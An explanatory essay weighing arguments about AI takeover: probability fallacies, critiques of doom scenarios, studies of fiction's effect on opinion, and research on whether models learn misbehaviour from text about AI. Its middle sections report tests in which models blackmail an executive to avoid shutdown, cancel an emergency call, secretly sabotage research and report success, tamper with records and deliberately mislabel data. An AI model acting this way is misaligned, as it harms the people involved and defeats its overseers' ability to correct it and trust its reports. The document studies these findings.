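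The forecasters committed the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. The invasion gave them a reason for the suspension, and an event is easier to believe when there is a reason for it. Details of this kind make a scenario more convincing even though each one makes it less probable.

Each uncertain step that a scenario requires lowers the chance of the whole scenario. If a scenario requires ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of only about 11 percent. A reader who finds every step plausible may conclude that the ending is likely.

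By contrast, an outcome with many possible routes can be much more likely than any one of them. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to some disaster, each with a 2 percent chance of happening. The chance that none leads to disaster is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 67 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 33 percent. A critic who correctly calls each route far-fetched would still be wrong to feel safe.

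A detailed scenario can be very improbable even when the outcome it illustrates is not. A commuter will probably be late for work at least once next month, but the chance that she will be late on the 14th because a swan is sitting on the railway line is tiny. Neither ridiculing the swan story nor telling it vividly shows whether she will be late.

The 33 percent figure depends on the routes being independent. Suppose instead that none of the twenty can succeed unless AI systems are badly misaligned, which has a 10 percent chance, and that each route then has an independent 20 percent chance of success. Every route still has a 2 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 10 percent, because every route fails if the systems are not badly misaligned.

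The 11 percent figure for all ten steps is correct if each 80 percent estimate already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people often estimate each step on its own, and multiplying those estimates is right only if the steps are independent. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that AI is a technology for which every step has a 95 percent chance of happening, and a 25 percent chance that it is one for which every step has only a 35 percent chance. Each step alone then has an 80 percent chance, but all ten together have about a 45 percent chance rather than 11, because the early steps happening is evidence that the later ones will too.

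People who multiply the probabilities of many steps often forget that the steps can depend on each other. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. The stages were far from independent, since whatever got him through the first few was likely to help him with the rest. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and it is the opposite of the one the forecasters made in 1982.

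Pessimists about AI seem to rely on only slightly longer chains of reasoning than optimists do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions that guests had reached on the Lex Fridman podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. If every premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, that difference would lower a conclusion's probability by only about 8 percent in relative terms, and many of the premises were statements of present fact, which are often much more likely than that to be true.

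How the premises fit together matters more. In the chains of reasoning that Koçak and colleagues extracted, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used three parallel arguments to conclude that catastrophic AI risks are manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI, relied on a single nested argument. Refuting one premise could therefore weaken Yampolskiy's case more than LeCun's, unless LeCun's three arguments share an assumption.

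### Film plots in predictions of takeover

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it is silly to dismiss AI takeover as science fiction, because self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. But in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI, he complains that the predictions simplify events as films do. In *The Imitation Game*, Turing works with a team of about six. He has a flash of insight in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German code within minutes. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park and refined their methods over months.

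In 2024, Lee found the same habits in the literature on takeover. One is describing a single moment that changes everything. Bostrom, for example, described an AI system that redesigns itself and might become superintelligent in minutes, hours or days. Lee replies that AI already helps to build AI and that the process is gradual. He counted more than 30 places where Meta had used its Llama models to filter or generate training data for Llama 3.1. Yet the number of people Meta credited rose from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1.

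Another stock character is the lone supervillain. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to gain control of the world by itself, but companies run many copies of each model for many customers, so a person threatened by one AI system could ask another for help. Lee also objects to the misunderstood genius, an AI whose advice is too clever for anyone to check. He points out that Turing had to explain his ideas to his superiors and make his machines simple enough for hundreds of ordinary operators to use.

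Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks have written scenarios with no lone villain, in which people gradually lose control of billions of AI systems. Lee suspects that these scenarios depend on imagining machines with human greed and ambition. The software that drives Waymo's taxis, by contrast, does not plan beyond the current ride.

Copies of one model share the same training, so if one has a dangerous flaw, the others probably do too, and a person who asks a second copy for help may be relying on the same flaw. An AI also wouldn't need to be greedy to seek power, because power is useful for most aims. One reader objected in a comment on the article that self-improvement would become the main driver of progress only once AI had replaced people at the last few stages, so progress could start gradually and still become fast later.

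Lee imagined a science chatbot suggesting that hacking into another data centre would speed up an experiment, and wrote that nobody would have a reason to let the chatbot do this. The hacking by AI agents in the summer of 2026 shows that an AI system can do such things without anyone deciding to allow them, though it does not show that the agents had broad ambitions.

None of Lee's replies depends on the resemblance to films, which is useful mainly as a hint about how a writer chose the details. If a scenario has a single villain because one villain is easier to write about, no evidence supports that detail and readers should ignore it, but they still have to consider the rest of the argument.

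### Parables and testable claims

Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, have particular reason to ask what argument is left without the stories, because one of the book's three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI called Sable. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers parables in place of evidence. The chapter meant to explain why AI systems will not want what their developers intend has an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a made-up company training an AI called Mink, and the critics find effectively no empirical research in it. They have a stake in the dispute, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by mentioning people who tell them it will destroy the world.

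Barnett and colleagues' best example of an argument that relies on fiction is about dragons. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that AI may improve slowly enough for people to adjust. They answer that if you tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how fast they grew, because the adults would roast you anyway. Barnett and colleagues point out that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame. The dragon argument looks very much like generalising from fictional evidence, which Yudkowsky himself has warned against. But Barnett and colleagues also use an imagined case, many generations of genetically enhanced humans, to argue that people can make a powerful new kind of being safe by trial and error.

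A parable is harmless if the argument holds without it. Without the dragons, the claim is that slow progress helps only if people learn something during the slow period that still works at the end. That is sensible, but it leaves open whether they will. Barnett and colleagues have some evidence that they might, because language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as developers found and fixed problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that fixes that work on a weak system may fail on one strong enough to resist them.

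The Sable story is useful only for showing how the steps of the takeover argument could fit together. It does not make takeover more probable, and its details are almost certainly wrong. When people object to the details, Yudkowsky usually answers that an amateur can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict any of its moves. That is true, but we know it partly because amateurs have lost to chess programs many thousands of times.

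Critics called such claims untestable before the book appeared. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review, the roboticist Rodney Brooks imagines handing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton knew nothing of electricity, so he could not have guessed that the phone needed recharging, or ruled out that it might turn lead into gold. Brooks concludes that nobody can falsify a claim about a technology so advanced that it seems like magic. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the belief in AI catastrophe unscientific, and asked what its testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it.

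Predictions about AI takeover are hard to test, partly because they often lack dates. No amount of waiting can disprove the claim that AI will eventually take over, and only a takeover could disprove the claim that it never will. A prediction that AI will take over by 2030 is testable, but a society that wants to prevent a takeover cannot wait for the result.

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also predicts something about the AI systems we already have, which is more reasonable than expecting anyone to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. They then argue that the theory would most naturally predict that these systems plot to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If that counts against the theory, the theory is testable. They would probably reply that Yudkowsky and Soares explain away every failed prediction. That would be a fair complaint about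 the two men, but it would not make the theory untestable.

Yudkowsky and Soares list observations that they think support their claims, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, AI models in an invented scenario choosing to let a person die to preserve themselves, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues see these as recognisably human kinds of bad behaviour, and therefore as evidence against the idea that AI has alien motives. That may be right, but a commenter on their essay replied that a human with superhuman abilities might also be a disaster.

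The sides also disagree about what an AI's good behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. We trust the coworker because we have long experience of people sharing food, and very few have poisoned anyone. Nobody has that experience with very capable AI, so the analogy relies on the low prior probability of harm that it is supposed to justify.

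People who worry about AI takeover also have to be consistent, and if they count the incidents on their list as evidence of danger, they have to accept that a clean record would have been reassuring. Suppose such incidents would have turned up by now in 90 percent of cases where the danger is real and 60 percent of cases where it is not. Seeing them then multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, while not seeing them would have multiplied the odds by 0.25 (10 percent divided by 40 percent).

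### What *AI 2027* was for

Some scenario writers try to make their work testable. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, imagines in dated instalments how companies might reach superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the companies race ahead and misaligned AI systems wipe out humanity, and in the other, the companies slow down and people stay in control.

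"AI 2027" calls predicting how superhuman AI would go an "impossible task", comparable to predicting how a third world war would go. But it notes that the US military still rehearses a war over Taiwan, and it gives two reasons for trying. Writing out the whole course of events makes people notice connections they had missed, and concrete predictions let others judge years later who was right. It also says that hardly anyone had described a plausible path to superintelligence, and it invites people who disagree to write their own.

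The AI 2027 team does not expect its story to come true as written. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that the story was the future that seemed most likely to the team, but that the real future would probably be quite different in many ways. These two statements are compatible. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, yet the chance of getting it is only 0.6 percent. Scott Alexander, another of the writers, was more cautious in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, calling the story closer to an "80th percentile fast scenario" than to the team's median, which means that roughly four out of five futures would be slower.

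Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded the first year's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026). They found that progress on the measures they had quantified was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, developments that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three. The AI Futures Project admitted in reply to a reader that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programming in early 2025. It had made that estimate before the research organisation METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

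So at least part of the scenario was falsifiable, and events fell short of what it predicted. The writers graded their own work, although the result was not especially flattering. A bigger limitation is that the numbers mostly concern how fast AI improves, which bears on step 1 of the takeover argument and part of step 4. We would have learned little from a perfect score about whether AI systems will have aims that conflict with ours, or whether people could still stop them.

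### Experiments on viewers and readers

If films had much influence on what people think about AI, we would expect reminding people of them to affect their opinions. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe in Good Authority how they tested this in 2018 with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked everyone which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind. The researchers also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

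Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened the opposition of the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction.

Young and Carpenter conclude that such films probably have no measurable effect on most people, which goes further than their experiment allows. A survey with 500 people in each half will often miss a difference smaller than about 0.18 standard deviations. The experiment also tested only the effect of a reminder. The people who did not get one had grown up in the same culture, and it isn't possible to assemble a comparison group of Americans who have never heard of killer robots.

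*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test, with 1,936 American adults. One group read that AI could "spell the end of humanity", a second read that it could solve many of the world's problems, a third read both claims and a fourth read neither. Each participant also saw one of four sets of pictures. The pictures included a Terminator robot and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Participants then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4.

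Support averaged 2.41 among people who read only the warning and 2.59 among those who read only the hopeful text, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. The pictures alone had no significant effect and accounted for about 0.2 percent of the variation in answers. They did seem to matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful text. But that gap is between the two most extreme of sixteen groups, and the combined effect accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation.

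Even the direction of any effect is uncertain. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a preliminary study at a London film event, found that people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. This may only be because people who like robots watch more films about them.

Stories can change attitudes in ways that are hard to guess from the plot. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, reports three experiments with dystopian fiction. The fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but contrary to what many had assumed, it did not reduce their trust in politics.

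Stories written to persuade may work better than films. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read about various AI risks. Every story raised concern, and those about an individual victim raised it slightly more than those with statistics. The most compelling story, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only invented one. The others came from news reports. Because the topics also differed, this does not prove that invented stories are more compelling than real ones, but people evidently did not discount the story much for being hypothetical.

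In experiments reported in *The As-If Machine* (2026), an AI tool helped people imagine an episode from their own lives in which a distant policy risk had become real. The risks felt closer to them afterwards, but the effect on their attitudes was less reliable. Feeling close to the risk was associated with a larger difference in attitudes to satellites than to science funding. Science funding gets about 30 times as much news coverage, so people may be easier to sway on subjects they have thought little about.

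Few of these studies measured how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages, including a vivid account of the near future and a news article that did not mention catastrophe. No passage clearly changed their views, but with fewer than 30 people per passage, only a large change would have shown up.

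*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. The attendees had chosen to come, there was no control group, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions, so there is no way to tell whether stories or arguments changed their estimates.

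## AI systems that learn from stories about AI

Films seem to have little measurable effect on what people think about AI. They could affect AI systems more, because developers train those systems on text that includes film plots, novels and decades of argument about machines that turn on their makers. A sceptic can therefore turn the science-fiction objection into a claim about how AI systems work. When a system blackmails someone in a test, the sceptic can say that it is only continuing a familiar kind of story, so the test is poor evidence of real danger. Researchers have begun to test this claim.

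### How a language model learns to be an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, developers give the model a huge collection of books, articles and web pages and adjust it until it is good at predicting what comes next. Predicting text well requires some grasp of the people in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story with a lukewarm reference, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate "personas". Some are based on real people, and others on fictional characters or on real and fictional AI systems.

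To turn the predictor into a chatbot, developers give it a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and have it write the Assistant's next reply. During post-training, the second stage of training, they reinforce the replies they like and discourage the ones they don't. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly refines a character the model could already simulate.

An experiment shows that descriptions alone can change this character. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. Marks and colleagues also started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". It almost certainly picked up the idea from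 writing about Bostrom's thought experiment, not from Anthropic training it to make paperclips.

If much of the text about AI describes AI behaving badly, training on that text might help to produce AI that behaves badly. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A commenter on *the void*, a 2025 essay about the Assistant character, argued that post-training might not remove the problem, because many different characters, including some deceptive ones, would behave well throughout it. The stories may influence which of these characters the model ends up with. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction above 10 percent, told the essay's author, nostalgebraist, that he agreed with nearly all of it but disagreed that discussing future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

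### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 leading models from several companies. In the best-known test, an AI system handles email for an invented company, Summit Bridge. The emails show that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe the system at 5 p.m. that day and is having an affair. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Explicit instructions not to do such things lowered the rate from 96 to 37 percent. In a more extreme test, Kyle was trapped in an overheated server room with little oxygen. A chart that Willison reproduces in *Agentic Misalignment* shows that seven of ten models cancelled the emergency call in more than half of runs.

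The obvious criticism is that the set-up invites a dramatic ending, since a reader who finds an affair, a deadline and a single person in charge of the shutdown within a few emails can guess that the affair is there to be used for blackmail. Anthropic deliberately left the models no ethical way to reach their goals, and noted that the models generally preferred ethical ways when they had them. It also conceded that putting so many important facts side by side may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun shown early in a play should later go off. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", policymakers in particular. The philosopher Costa (2026) argues that researchers' habit of attributing intentions and personas to AI systems affected both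 how they built the tests and how they interpreted them.

The results count against one version of the criticism, that the models knew it was a game and played along. Claude used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A model knowingly playing a game should have shown the opposite pattern. This doesn't rule out imitation, though, because characters in thrillers also believe their situation is real.

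The rival explanation comes from step 3 of the takeover argument, which holds that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. A commentary by LawAI takes this view, arguing that the models' behaviour is best understood through the incentives that a threat of replacement creates for a goal-seeking agent. The results of another test fit this explanation fairly well. All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs when the company's new direction conflicted with their goals, even though no one had threatened to replace them.

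In another variation, Anthropic told models that a better model with the same goals would replace them. A system that pursued only its goals would have no reason to resist, since the replacement would serve them at least as well. Some models still resorted to blackmail, and one reason they gave was that "self-preservation is critical". That sounds more like a film character than a system following the logic of step 3. Other models wrote that they did not trust the replacement's real motives, which would give a goal-directed system a reason to resist. This written reasoning is weak evidence for either explanation, because a model imitating a scheming machine would also write down a scheme.

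### Anthropic's search for the cause

Anthropic later investigated why its own models had done this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally rewarded blackmail. Training for other purposes, such as improving its abilities, might have caused the behavior as a side effect. Or post-training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do.

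They concluded that the gap between training and testing was largely responsible for the model's behaviour in the blackmail test. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary chat, while the test had it acting alone and using tools. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that post-training had partly attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, although the model still misbehaved fairly often under that name.

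Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the expectations a model acquires in pretraining. They had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. They trained a base model, which had only been through pretraining, on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories. Misbehaviour fell significantly, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. Training on a larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent.

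The improvement lasted through further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and developers reward good results. A comparison model without the extra documents also improved during this training. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training did not cause the blackmail. But they used only exercises intended to make the model harmless, so the result is weak evidence about whether other exercises, such as those for coding, had made the model's behavior worse earlier.

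The experiments also did not isolate science fiction as the cause. The blog post says only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science-fiction stories. Anthropic was less careful on X, where it named the original source as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Leistner, 2026, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*). That description covers news, essays and research as well as novels. To test whether such text was the cause, Anthropic would have had to remove it and train a model again. Good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad stories had not caused it, just as aspirin cures headaches that a lack of aspirin did not cause.

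One of the most effective remedies contained no stories. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Average misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22 percent to roughly 1 percent. When they instead used about ten times as much text in which an AI simply turned down temptations like those in the tests, the figure fell only to 15 percent. Training on responses that explained the ethical reasons for refusing worked much better.

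Misalignment can also start without a story about AI. *Natural emergent misalignment*, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examined reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without achieving the task's purpose. Models that learned to do this then misbehaved in other ways. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard safety training made the models behave in chats but not when they were acting as agents. Training on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour eliminated the wider misalignment, so text still played a part.

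### Misbehaviour that looks less like a film

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) follows up the blackmail study by looking for other kinds of misconduct in newer models. It describes simulated cases of AI agents secretly sabotaging research, helping with fraud, mislabelling data and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

In the sabotage scenario, a model objects to an experiment that its fictional employer is about to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. The other 11 models interfered secretly only once in 220 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered openly. In the fraud scenario, a founder wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's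 records in all 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none.

The mislabelling experiment is more informative about motives, because Lynch and colleagues changed only one sentence. They asked models to judge whether another AI had obeyed its instructions in transcripts where it had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The stated consequences of the label clearly affected Claude Mythos Preview's answers. It gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time when told that the "non-compliant" label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, and 16.7 percent of the time when told that the "compliant" label would be used this way instead.

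Few of these cases resemble *The Terminator*. Removing an awkward line from a spreadsheet is a crime that office workers commit, and several of the other models were apparently trying to protect someone. The training text also contains many accounts of dishonest bookkeepers and whistleblowers, so a defender of the imitation theory could reply that the models were imitating those. But the theory would then explain almost any behaviour that people have written about, and science fiction would no longer have a special role in it.

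These rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios to suit particular models. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether its suspicion affected what it did.

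### Training models on different descriptions of AI

A more direct way to test self-fulfilling misalignment is to train several models from scratch and vary only the text about AI in their training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that have 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the largest commercial models have.

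The researchers trained four models. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The third was trained on ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems behaving badly, and the fourth on ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems behaving well in similar situations. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

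Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, inspired by a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI must design its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals while deceiving the people who check it. The researchers had written the added documents around 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources. They held back another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents had not covered.

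The table shows how often models chose the misaligned answer. The last column shows results on the article questions after post-training, when the model was told that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In the last two rows, the bad-AI documents came only near the end of pretraining.

| Training text | Article questions | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
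| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Bad-AI documents in the last 9% of training | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad-AI documents in the final 1% of training | 74% | 68% | 43% |

The results from before post-training mostly support the idea that models learn how to behave from descriptions of AI. Filtering out text about AI made misaligned answers less common, and adding examples of good AI behavior made them much rarer, even on the held-out questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is less consistent. Adding them throughout training raised the rate of misaligned answers on article questions only from 45 to 51 percent, about what random guessing would give, and made no difference on the held-out questions. Adding them late had a much larger effect on both sets.

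After post-training, contrary to the simple account, the model that had read about bad AI throughout its training chose the misaligned answer less often than the model trained on ordinary text, at 21 percent against 34 percent. It even did better than the model that had read almost nothing about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has read a lot about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, perhaps because it represents that behaviour more clearly. But the models that read the same kind of documents late in training chose the misaligned answer 42 and 43 percent of the time, more often than the model trained on ordinary text. The timing of the documents evidently matters, but nobody has a good explanation of why.

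These experiments provide even less evidence about fiction. The filter removed anything that mentioned Skynet or HAL 9000, but also anything that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, and it caught a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. The added documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science-fiction passages and film plots. Tice and colleagues also tried using only fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind AI companion, but this worked much less well than the documents about specific situations. They think this may be because so much of a story is scenery and plot, or because a small model can't apply the lesson of a gentle story to a high-stakes decision. Anthropic's stories did help, but its models were more capable and its stories described the reasons for the AI's decisions in detail.

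The researchers also trained only one model on each mixture, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance. Their models were too weak to act as agents, so the questions measure which answer a model picks, not what it would do with access to a company's email.

### What imitation would change

Even if imitation explains most of the blackmail, the misconduct could still do harm. If an AI agent leaks a customer's medical records because its training text is full of leaks, the records are still public. AI agents have also hacked real organisations, so their misconduct is not confined to invented companies.

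Imitation also supports step 2 of the takeover argument, since misalignment includes any behaviour that developers did not intend, whatever its cause. Anthropic meant to build a helpful assistant, but the model it trained would blackmail an executive in some circumstances. If it learned this from old stories that nobody had thought to worry about, the case shows how training can instil behaviour that developers didn't choose.

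The objection is much more effective against step 3, the claim that capable, goal-directed systems tend to resist shutdown whatever their goals are. Suppose that if this claim were true, we would see results like Anthropic's 90 percent of the time. If it were false and models had never read about AI, we might see them only 10 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of 9. Someone who was 50 percent confident in the claim before seeing the results would become 90 percent confident. But if models readily imitate stories about AI, we might see the same results 75 percent of the time even if the claim were false. The ratio would then be only 1.2, and the person's confidence would rise to about 55 percent. The blackmail experiments would add little support for step 3, though the reasoning behind it would be unaffected.

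If the behavior comes from imitation, that is also fairly good news, because it suggests a remedy. Developers can add better examples to the training text, which seems to work better than deleting the bad ones, so people don't need to stop writing about AI risk. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in these tests, but good results on such tests may not carry over to other situations. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios much like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

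The remedy might also work less well if future models learn more from being rewarded for results and less from imitating text. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for all of a model's behaviour even now, or whether the underlying model has some agency of its own.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out how much of the resistance to shutdown is imitation, researchers would need to train two models capable enough to work as agents, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text without any fiction or non-fiction in which an AI resists control. They would then give both models the same training in completing long tasks. Finally, they would test how each model behaves when someone is about to switch it off, and vary whether the shutdown would prevent it from completing its task.

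If the models are imitating stories about AI, the model trained without such stories should rarely resist shutdown, while the model trained on them should often resist, even when a replacement would finish the job just as well. If step 3 is right, both should resist, but mainly when shutdown would prevent the task from being completed, and more capable models should do so more consistently. The results could well be mixed, since both explanations could be partly true.

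Even the filtered model would have been trained on text about people who fight to stay alive, and it might imitate them. Researchers could test for this by removing some of that text too, though it would be hard to remove all of it without removing most of literature. Training a third model on text with only the fiction about AI removed would show whether novels and films affect a model's behavior more than news and research do.

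Such an experiment would be expensive. Each of the small models that Tice and colleagues trained cost about $35,000, and one that could run a company's email would cost far more. A cheaper first step would be to repeat the blackmail test with existing models in a less dramatic setting, where the emails are mostly routine and the model has legitimate ways to object to being replaced.

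## What follows from an event never having happened

Nobody disputes the first premise of the no-precedent objection, since nothing, machine or otherwise, has ever taken control from humanity. The dispute is about premise 2, the claim that we should think an event unlikely if nothing of its kind has ever happened.

### The objection at its best

A long record without an event is evidence that the event is rare. Suppose a parish has kept records for 300 years, and the river has never reached the church door. If floods that high came once in 50 years on average, the chance of 300 years without one would be about 0.2 percent. If they came once in 1,000 years, it would be about 74 percent. The record is more than 300 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one, and a villager who ignores it because she has heard a frightening story about a flood is making a mistake.

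Sceptics often add that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a maxim that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. Bayes' rule supports it for any claim with a low prior. Someone who gives AI takeover a 1 in 1,000 chance needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach even odds. An expert's warning with a ratio of 8 would raise her estimate only to about 0.8 percent.

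Ordinary evidence can be enough to make an improbable event believable, though. The chance that a particular set of six numbers will win a lottery may be 1 in 14 million, but people rightly believe a newspaper that prints the winning numbers, because a misprint would be very unlikely to produce that particular set. Several modest pieces of evidence can also add up. Three independent pieces with a likelihood ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000.

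The maxim also does not specify which claims are extraordinary. AI takeover, unlike a perpetual-motion machine, would break no known law of physics. It is extraordinary only because it would be an enormous and unprecedented change. To say how low its prior probability should be, the objector has to estimate it from the historical record.

### What zero occurrences in n trials imply

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to do this in the eighteenth century. Suppose an event has some fixed but unknown chance p of happening in each trial, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The event then fails to happen in n independent trials in a row. The probability of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, so small values of p become more credible and large ones less. The estimate for the next trial is the average of p, weighted by how credible each value now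 is:

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

After ten trials without the event, Laplace's rule gives 1/12, or 8.3 percent. After 100 it gives 1/102, or about 1 percent.

The rule assumes that all values of p are equally likely at the start. Many statisticians prefer a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, because many things nearly always happen or hardly ever do. A Beta(a, b) prior works as if the event had already happened a times and failed to happen b times, so after n trials without it the estimate is a/(a + b + n). For Beta(0.5, 0.5) that is 0.5/(n + 1), or about 4.5 percent after ten trials and 0.5 percent after 100.

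A third person might start out much more sceptical, with a Beta(1, 99) prior, which puts the chance at 1 percent before any trials.

| Prior | Formula | No trials | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 1/(n + 2) | 50% | 8.3% | 0.98% | 0.10% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5/(n + 1) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1/(n + 100) | 1% | 0.91% | 0.50% | 0.09% |

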